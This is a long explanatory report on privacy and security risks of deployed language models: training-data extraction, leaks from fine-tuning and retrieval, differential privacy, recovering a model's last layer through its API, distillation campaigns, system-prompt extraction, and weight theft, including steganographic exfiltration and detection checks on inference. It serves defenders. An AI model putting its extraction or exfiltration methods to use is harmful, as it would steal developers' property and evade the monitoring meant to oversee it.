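Nearly all the text in these experiments was already on the web or in bookshops, so some people doubt that extraction does much harm. Few readers would pay $120 in fees for an imperfect copy of a novel. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost Liu and colleagues about $11,500, and notes that they needed the books to write the prompts and to pick out the matching fragments. Even the ChatGPT researchers could confirm a leak only by finding the same text in a public source.

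This method of checking cannot reveal how much private text a model has memorised, because developers keep their training data secret and an outsider who recovers a private letter has nothing to compare it with. Memorised public text can also cause harm. Somebody who removes a phone number from a web page cannot remove it from a model that trained on the page. Authors also object that a copy inside a commercial product may infringe their rights even if nobody would use it to read the book. A German court accepted a version of this argument in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI has appealed, while two American rulings found that training can be fair use, with limitations.

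Researchers used public text largely because they could check it, but the process that stores a famous opening chapter can also store a customer's complaint. The model may be the only place an outsider could find that complaint, so the sceptics' case, though good for novels, does not extend to a company's own records.

### Fine-tuning on customer records

Suppose the company behind the financial assistant fine-tunes its model on past client correspondence so that the answers follow its house style. The client records now affect the model's weights, but the weights don't preserve the records' access restrictions. Every user queries the same model, including users who aren't authorized to see those records.

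Some features of fine-tuning increase the risk. The dataset is usually small, so training often goes through it several times, which has the same effect as repeating records in the data. In their 2023 study, Nasr and colleagues extracted more training data from models that had gone through it more often. Business letters also follow templates, so an attacker who has received one letter from the company knows how the others begin and can add another client's name to make a prompt that closely resembles a training record.

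Little research addresses this situation directly. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of assistants that handle tasks such as bookings. These assistants turn a customer's words into a structured record, such as a destination, date and number of passengers. Their memorisation involves copying details into these records and depends heavily on the conversation so far, so tests designed for ordinary prose may not measure it well.

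Unlike the researchers who attacked ChatGPT, a deployer that fine-tunes a model knows exactly what data it used. It can give the model the beginning of each record and count how often the rest appears. It can also insert invented records into the training data, such as a fictitious client with a random account number, and see whether anyone can extract them. Sampling many answers to each prompt can reveal memorised text that greedy decoding misses. A low extraction rate would still not prove that the model is safe, as the ChatGPT result shows.

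Deployers should also withdraw old versions of a model. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, 2024) found that different prompts, smaller models and earlier versions reveal different passages of training data, and that an attacker who combined them could extract up to twice as much as from a single attack. A company that keeps last year's fine-tuned model online for a few old applications gives attackers a second source of training data.

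### Leaks from a document store

The assistant may also reveal a client's file that it has just retrieved. To the client, this looks the same as a leak of memorised training data, but the model copied the file from its context, where the deployer's software had put it. The leak happens because the software retrieved a document this user had no right to see, or because a planted instruction sent the document to somebody else.

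Exposed text may come from the model's weights or from the document store used for retrieval, and the remedies differ. A deployer can often identify the source by asking the same question several times with retrieval switched off. If the text still appears, it is probably in the weights. If it never does, the document store is the more likely source, although a memorised passage may need a longer prompt to bring it out.

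| What leaked | Where the model got it | Main remedy | What will not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage from a published book | The developer's training data | The developer's safeguards, and better data preparation for the next model | The deployer's file permissions |
| A client record from the fine-tuning data | The weights of the fine-tuned model | Withdraw the model, remove the record and train again from the original model | Deleting the training file |
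| A client's file from the document store | The context | Check the user's permissions before retrieving the file | Deduplication or differential privacy |

Even without a leak, data is easier to change in a document store than in a model's weights. Once a deployer corrects or deletes a file in the store, the next answer will no longer draw on the old version. Removing a record from the weights means retraining the model, which can become urgent if data protection law requires the company to erase the record. Facts about individual clients therefore belong in a store with access checks, while fine-tuning is better suited to tone and format, which the deployer can teach with invented examples.

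### Deduplication and output filters

Since repetition increases memorisation, developers remove repeated passages before training, but the benefit can be small. Nasr and colleagues compared two pairs of Pythia models, with one model in each pair trained on deduplicated data. For the smaller pair, deduplication reduced the estimated number of extractable passages from about 4.4 million to 4.1 million. For the larger pair, the estimate stayed at about 6.8 million. They attribute this to deduplication too coarse to catch many of the repeats. Carlini and colleagues also found in 2022 that models memorise some passages that appear only a few times in the training data.

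Company data needs particular care because it often repeats text across files that are not identical. In an e-mail thread, each reply may quote all the earlier messages, so the first message can appear in a dozen different files. A program that removes only identical files will keep every copy.

Output filters are meant to stop memorised text from reaching the user, but they don't remove it from the model. They have some effect. Liu and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's lower scores to its filters, and Ahmed and colleagues found that Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material. But Ahmed and colleagues reduced these interruptions by changing the settings and rewording the request. With Claude, asking for shorter replies was enough to avoid refusals.

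A deployer can build a more precise filter for its own data, since it can compare every answer with the records used in fine-tuning and block anything that looks like an account number. This will catch accidental leaks and simple attacks, but it will miss an account number that the model spells out in words or splits between two answers. Limiting prompt length also makes extraction harder, as Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2022, but it's impractical for an assistant that has to read long documents.

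### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let S be any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

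Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including the record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The limit also applies to anything an attacker does with the finished model, however many queries they send.

Suppose a client's record contains a random six-digit code. An attacker who guesses once has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, even if the model never trained on the record. The table shows the highest chance each ε permits if the model did train on the record. It also shows how confident an attacker who starts at 50% could become that the record was in the training data. Both columns leave out δ.

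| ε | e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest chance of producing the code | Highest confidence that the record was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in a million | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 2,981 in a million, or about 0.3% | 99.97% |

An ε of 2 gives only moderate protection against membership inference but excellent protection against extraction of the code. These are worst-case limits on an attack's success, and real attacks usually achieve less. δ must be very small, because a procedure that published a client's whole record with probability δ would still satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

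Differentially private training limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise to the combined adjustment. The noise hides the effect of any one example, but the model can still learn patterns shared by thousands of examples.

Differential privacy's guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If a client's code appears in ten separate records, their combined limit is roughly ten times ε. With an ε of 2 for each record, the multiplier becomes e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million, which is too large to offer practical protection. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2022 that differential privacy does not prevent memorisation of heavily repeated text. A deployer should therefore remove repeats first and, where possible, define a record as everything belonging to one client.

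Training with differential privacy is slower and more expensive, and it produces a less capable model. Google's VaultGemma, a model with about one billion weights released in September 2025, shows how much capability can be lost. Google trained it from scratch with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with 50-token prefixes from the training data, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

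A deployer can avoid part of that drawback by starting from an ordinary model and applying differential privacy only while fine-tuning on its own records. This protects those records but not the developer's original training data. The deployer needs control of the training procedure, which it has when it fine-tunes an open model on its own machines. With a hosted fine-tuning service, it can use this method only if the developer offers the option.

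## Copying a model through its public interface

An attacker with query access can also try to copy the model itself, which is called model extraction. In one form, parameter recovery, the attacker calculates some of the model's weights from its outputs. In the other, distillation, the attacker trains another model to imitate a large number of the model's answers. The best-known parameter recovery attack obtained only one layer of the models it targeted. Distillation produces an imperfect imitation, but in 2026 three American developers said that others were attempting it on a large scale.

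### Calculating the last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered exact information about the weights of commercial language models, which they believe nobody had done before. Their attack exploits the last step in a model's calculation. The earlier layers reduce the prompt p to a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, written g(p). The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The result z is a list of scores, one per token:

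z = W · g(p)

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup> over all tokens j.

The number h is the model's width, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, an open model, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. All 32,000 scores therefore depend on only 4,096 numbers, which restricts the combinations of scores the model can produce.

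A toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two shows how this reveals the width.

| Token | Row of W | Scores for prompt A, hidden vector (2, 1) | Scores for prompt B, hidden vector (1, 3) | Scores for prompt C, hidden vector (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fell | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| profit | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| cash | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
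| debt | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The attacker sees only the scores. Doubling each score for prompt A and subtracting the corresponding score for prompt B gives exactly the score for prompt C. The scores for any fourth prompt would also be a mixture of those for A and B. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit such a pattern, so the attacker can conclude that the width is two. In general, the table of scores has rank at most h, and its rank reaches h once the attacker has tried enough different prompts.

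Rounding errors blur the pattern in a real model, so Carlini and colleagues calculated singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. They then looked for where these values suddenly become tiny. On five of six open models, the result was within one dimension of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, and they found that this model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

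The same calculation recovers W, with one ambiguity. Doubling the first number in every row of the toy matrix and halving the first number in every hidden vector would leave all the scores the same, so an attacker could not tell the two versions apart by querying the model. In general, the attacker learns W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix.

### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a bias to chosen tokens' scores to encourage or prevent certain words. The researchers used the bias to bring four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bias to find how each token's score compared with the reference token's, and repeated this until they had enough scores.

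With OpenAI's permission, they tried the attack on five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the whole matrix only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data.

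What Carlini and colleagues obtained is not enough to run a copy of the model. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer's matrix would hold about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. They see no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, whose calculations are not simple multiplications. They also see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. However, the model's width gives a rough idea of its total size, which developers often keep secret.

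Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. One change they suggest is refusing requests that both use the bias and ask for log probabilities. That would make the attack about ten times more expensive but would not stop it, because an attacker can still adjust the biases until the model outputs a different token and infer the scores from that. Removing the bias would stop every version of the attack in the paper, but some customers need it to control the format of answers. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack and preserve some of those uses.

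### How distillation works

In distillation, the copier sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker model, the student, on the answers. This doesn't require scores or biases. The copier can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts, as a reward model would. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

The most valuable material is often the reasoning trace, the steps that many current models write out before they answer. It gives the student model an example of how to reach the answer as well as the answer. Developers usually show users only a summary of the trace, so people copying a model try to make it output the full version.

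A student model still needs its own basic training and the computers to run it. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, but can transfer selected skills to a smaller model that costs less to operate.

### What the developers alleged

On 12 February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it recognised the campaign in real time and protected Gemini's reasoning traces. It did not say who was responsible, but attributed such attempts generally to companies and researchers around the world.

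OpenAI made a more specific accusation the same day, in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to The News, OpenAI said that users of accounts associated with employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had hidden their origin by connecting through third-party services, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts.

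Anthropic said it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated pattern. Details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

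The alleged volumes then grew. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives the figures Anthropic published in September. These cover periods of different lengths, so the table adds a daily average.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
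| Moonshot AI | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

*Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (Tom's Hardware) reports a much lower figure for Alibaba, 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The figure comes from a letter Anthropic sent to two senators. The periods overlap, so either the traffic rose sharply in July or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

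### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic is the only source for these counts and for the claim that the accounts were fraudulent. It described its evidence in February but did not publish the underlying records. It also has a commercial and political interest in these allegations. Liu (2026) points out in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic used them to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic reasoned that the Chinese models' rapid progress depends partly on copying American ones, and so doesn't show that the controls have failed.

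The US government has since supported the main accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted and described how it disguised its requests. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* adds that they thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but their government is in a trade dispute with China. The developers hold the records of who queried their models.

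The Reuters investigation used different evidence: more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. It found that Chinese researchers and companies widely use American models' outputs to train their own. This makes the general accusation much more credible, but it does not confirm the number of fake accounts or queries attributed to any company.

The number of exchanges also does not show how much a student model improved. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

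### The replies from China

The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed reported that none of the three named in February had responded by the time it published, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the accusation in June. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the improvements in its Kimi K3 model and credits them to changes in the model's design. This denial does not address the claim that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts.

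China's Ministry of Commerce called the American accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back a rival. His comments appeared in the state-run Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

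### What the US government did

Most of the government's measures up to the autumn were warnings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors of distilling American models in an April memo. According to TechRadar, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American exporters generally need a licence to supply.

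Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any company on that list for distillation by mid-October. A rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, but it does not cover distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably affect Chinese companies sooner than limits on computing power, because teacher outputs are most useful for improving existing models. He said limits on computing power would do more to delay new flagship models.

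### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Google calls distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft. Reuters reports that distillation is not illegal. When US officials raised the subject in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft, but made no firm commitment.

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "distillation" for both the technique and the way a company gets access to the teacher model. Anthropic describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, but accuses competitors of using false accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its ban on access from China. Breach of contract is the most straightforward charge because, as Liu notes, most leading providers of closed models explicitly forbid customers to distil them.

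A developer's terms may not bind a company that buys old chatbot conversations from a third party, because that company may never have accepted them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than querying the model directly.

Copying a model through its public interface is harder to call theft when the copier has paid for ordinary answers, because the developer sold those answers and still has its model. The word fits better when the copier extracts reasoning that the developer hides. VOA reports that OpenAI disrupted one such effort and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

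Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the companies complaining are also accused of training on other people's work without permission. This doesn't excuse the use of false accounts, but it weakens any general argument that learning from someone else's output is theft. A court would probably have to consider how the copier got access and what it took.

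### Defences and their limits

Returning fewer scores is effective against parameter recovery but does little against distillation, which needs only the text the model returns to paying customers. Developers can hide reasoning traces, and Anthropic has tried to make this more secure. Zhou describes a feature called "preserved thinking", which stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract more of the model's reasoning.

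Rate limits restrict how many requests an account can send. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers would exceed, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt normal business. To limit a campaign's total requests, the developer must recognise which accounts belong to it.

Identity checks make false accounts more expensive. Anthropic has tightened them in programmes for students, start-ups and security researchers, which copiers had often exploited. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and such networks replace an account as soon as Anthropic bans it. Stricter checks also drive away legitimate customers, a trade-off that Toner (2026) described to a Senate committee in April.

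Providers try to detect copying by looking for many accounts that send similar prompts about the same narrow skill. A single request to analyse data is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Copiers respond by mixing their requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. This is a large effect if accurate, but Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it has found. It said the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, which could still mean up to 1,000 blocked requests a month for a deployer that sends a million.

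Google also says it can degrade the performance of a student model trained on Gemini's answers, but it doesn't explain how. A deployer would want to know whether the answers it receives from Gemini could get worse if the system mistook it for someone trying to copy the model.

Watermarking gives the developer evidence of copying after it has happened. The software slightly favours certain tokens according to a secret pattern, which anyone who knows it can detect in a long enough text. A student model trained on many watermarked answers may pick up part of this preference. However, the copier can weaken the pattern by having another model reword the answers, and a student that learns only from the teacher's grades receives no watermarked text. Finding the pattern also wouldn't prove that anybody broke a contract, because people post chatbot answers on public web pages that other developers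 use for training.

### A deployer's fine-tuned model

Google Threat Intelligence Group says that model extraction poses little risk to ordinary users and mainly threatens developers and organisations that offer models as a service. A deployer that sells access to its own fine-tuned model belongs to the second group. Google gives the example of a model tuned for financial data analysis, which a competitor might copy to build a rival product.

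The financial assistant from the first section fits this description. A rival could sign up as a client, ask several thousand questions about company accounts and train a small model on the replies. The rival would need far fewer questions than someone copying a general-purpose model, because the assistant does a narrower job. Google advises such organisations to monitor their interfaces for signs of extraction. The deployer can also set limits for each client based on normal use, and return only text.

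Attackers may also be able to copy a deployer's retrieval system. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes cheap, accurate imitations of OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models, which produce the lists of numbers (embeddings) used in retrieval. With a good imitation, an attacker can privately test which wording makes a planted document rank highly. Keeping embeddings out of responses makes imitation harder, but if the deployer uses a commercial model, an attacker who identifies it can buy access to it.

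### System instructions

Some products consist of little more than a hosted model and carefully written system instructions. A competitor who obtains the instructions can use them with the same hosted model to get a very similar product without distillation. A few simple queries can often recover the instructions, as described in the first section. The attacker can then check the result by asking again in different words, since invented text is more likely to change between attempts than text copied from the model's context.

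A deployer can put a random phrase in the model's instructions and block any answer that contains it. This catches a word-for-word leak but misses a translation or summary of the instructions. The deployer can also tell the model to keep its instructions secret, but this helps only when the model complies.

Leaked instructions can also help an attacker write a prompt injection, because they often name the available tools and describe when the model should use them. The deployer should therefore design the product to stay secure even if a competitor publishes the instructions.

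### Customer accounts as a channel

Copiers need accounts that look legitimate, such as a deployer's. Software usually identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a long password that works for anyone who steals it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They were not distilling Claude, but a copier could also use a stolen key, and the deployer would be billed. Giving each application its own key with a spending limit would reduce the damage and make unusual use easier to notice.

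The deployer's own customers may also try to copy the hosted model. If the deployer's product passes almost any question to the model, a customer can collect answers through it, and the developer will see only the deployer's account. If the developer then suspends that account, every customer loses the service. A deployer that logs requests by customer can identify the one responsible and block only them.

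Stored conversations also need protection, since Martindale warns that people copying a model may buy them. The conversations are useful for training and may contain clients' private information, so contracts with analytics firms and other suppliers should forbid reselling them.

Legitimate work can also resemble distillation. A deployer that asks the same detailed question about 10,000 companies overnight sends many repetitive requests on a narrow subject, much as someone copying the model would. It is sensible to tell the developer about such jobs in advance and ask how to appeal a block. Anthropic resumed charging for certain blocked requests in September, so a deployer blocked by mistake may also be charged.

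A deployer may want to distill a model itself, for example by training a small, cheap model on a large model's answers. It should check the developer's terms first, since most leading providers forbid this without permission. Google Cloud offers distillation as a service, so customers who follow its terms avoid this problem.

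## Protecting model weights from theft

An attacker who steals a model's weights has the model itself, and the developer cannot take it back. Copying a model by querying it produces an imitation at best.

### What the file gives a thief

A thief with the weights can run the model without fees, request limits or account bans. They need suitable computers and must know the model's architecture (how its layers fit together), but they may be able to work that out from the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

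The thief can also remove the safeguards. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic was able to ban people who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. A developer has no such oversight of a model on a private machine, and the machine's owner can alter the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. CBS News was describing models with published weights, but the same is true of stolen models.

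A thief who has the weights can also study the model's internals, which makes it easier to find jailbreaks and recover training data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) adds that weights can reveal some of the techniques the developer used to create them.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's report covers the theft of secret weights but does not cover tampering with them. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff members of leading AI companies, and identified 38 attack routes in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and forgotten backup copies. Others involve bribery, eavesdropping, compromised suppliers or an armed break-in. The list also includes model extraction and distillation.

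The experts rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. They judged that eight routes were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that prepares only for criminals may overlook them. Other routes are open to almost anyone. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

Defending against one route of attack does not block the others. The breach at the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Similarly, encrypting the main copy of the weights will not stop someone from stealing another copy that a researcher left on an unprotected server.

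### RAND's five security levels

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, matches one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for staff, an outside penetration test |
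| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outbound data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight independent layers |

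An independent layer is one that should hold even if every other layer fails.

The main change from SL2 to SL3 is that the organisation no longer trusts its own staff with the weights. Researchers can work with the model only through software that makes copying difficult. Even a function that returns a single weight per request will return all of them if somebody calls it often enough. RAND suggests three solutions: functions that the security team has checked for this problem, a server with a strict cap on its output, or a room with no network connection that nobody can take a storage device into or out of. RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights.

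At SL4 the organisation also stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. It limits outbound data with a cable or device that physically cannot carry more than the limit, because an attacker may take control of a program that sets the limit.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less certain than those for the lower levels.

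### How long the weights take to leave

Limiting outbound data can slow a theft because a large model's weights take up far more space than its answers. Suppose a model has P parameters, each stored in b bits, and an attacker can send r bits per second. The time needed to send the whole file is

T = P × b / r

A model with one trillion one-byte parameters takes up 1 TB, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Copying it out at 10 Mbit/s would take about nine days. RAND's example of an SL4 transfer limit is 5% of the file's size per year. For this model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 13,000 bits per second, so stealing the whole file would take 20 years.

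Compression shrinks the file a thief has to steal. A model compressed for everyday use has to work immediately, but a thief can compress the weights much further and repair the damage with more training after the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter. After further training on a billion tokens, it scored only 1.6% lower on a general knowledge test. They also suggest that 0.1 bits per parameter might be enough for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on a test of the repaired model.

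The table applies these figures to the trillion-parameter model.

| Bits per parameter | File size | Time at 10 Mbit/s | Time at 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no further compression) | 1 TB | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| 4 (common in ordinary use) | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 10 years |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 144 GB | 32 hours | 2.9 years |
| 0.1 (suggested for a larger model) | 12.5 GB | 2.8 hours | 3 months |

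RAND advises organisations to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file.

A faster theft also gives the defender less time to notice it. In Brown and colleagues' model, the defender has a fixed probability p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft lasting T days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>. If p is 5%, a thief who needs 9.3 days has a 62% chance of finishing undetected, and one who needs 32 hours has a 93% chance.

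Attackers can also split the weights between several servers. Ten servers that each send a tenth of a 1 TB file at 10 Mbit/s will finish in about 22 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the extreme case of 10,000 servers, which would need 80 seconds at that speed. The organisation therefore has to limit the total that leaves all its servers. If it ran 1,000 installations and allowed each of them 50 GB a year, an attacker who controlled them all could take 1 TB in about a week.

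Separate allowances can easily add up. RAND suggests, for example, that perhaps 50 approved researcher accounts could each receive 1 GB of output a month. Together they could take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of the trillion-parameter model, although RAND elsewhere gives 1% a year as an example of a suitable total.

The experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits are practical. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 KB. At that rate, 50 GB a year would serve about 4,500 people. This might be enough for a company's internal assistant, but it is far too little for a popular chatbot, and images or speech would use up the allowance much sooner.

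### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A service with many customers has to send out a lot of data, and an attacker who controls one of its servers can hide pieces of the weights in the answers. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. For example, the attacker could choose between two equally natural words depending on whether the next bit of the file is 0 or 1, then collect the answers through fake customer accounts.

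Text can carry little hidden data. Suppose 10,000 fake accounts each receive ten pages a day, and a tenth of that text can carry stolen data. The attacker would collect 30 MB a day and need about 91 years to steal 1 TB. Images, audio and video can carry much more hidden data.

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model produced each answer. Software that chooses tokens at random normally uses numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation and flag tokens that the model was unlikely to choose. Because of small differences between computers, even honest results don't always match, so the check must allow some mismatches, which an attacker can exploit. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the output's information capacity, so a theft that would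 have taken one day would take more than 200. According to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), such checks can slow the theft of a whole model but cannot stop small secrets from leaking.

### Encrypting weights during use

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. Anyone who controls the server can then copy them from its memory. Confidential computing runs the model in a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to keep out even the server's administrators.

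RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting model weights, though it was not ready for routine use in mid-2024. RAND sets three conditions for it: the hardware must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must never leave the protected environment, and only approved code that outputs nothing except the model's answers may run there. If the approved code could also output weights, the encryption would offer very little protection.

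According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), commercial hardware still fell short in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, relied on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code. Manufacturers did not claim to protect against physical attacks. A deployer that rents confidential computing should therefore ask which attacks the supplier excludes.

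### Leaks on record, and thefts of other things

RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model whose performance approached GPT-4's and said an employee of a customer with early access was responsible. Neither leak required a break-in, because people outside each company already had the weights.

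The small number of public cases is a poor measure of how often theft happens. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

News reports of "stolen AI" often concern source code or chip designs rather than model weights. In 2022, for example, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft. Code can help a competitor build a similar system, but it does not contain a trained model. Chip designs are even further from weights, since they help a rival make the hardware that models run on.

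Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it takes up so little space. An engineer can give away a valuable training method in a conversation or a conference talk, and limiting outbound data will not prevent this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to know-how in 2026 and identified 44 attack routes. They recommend dividing the knowledge between teams so that few people know all of it.

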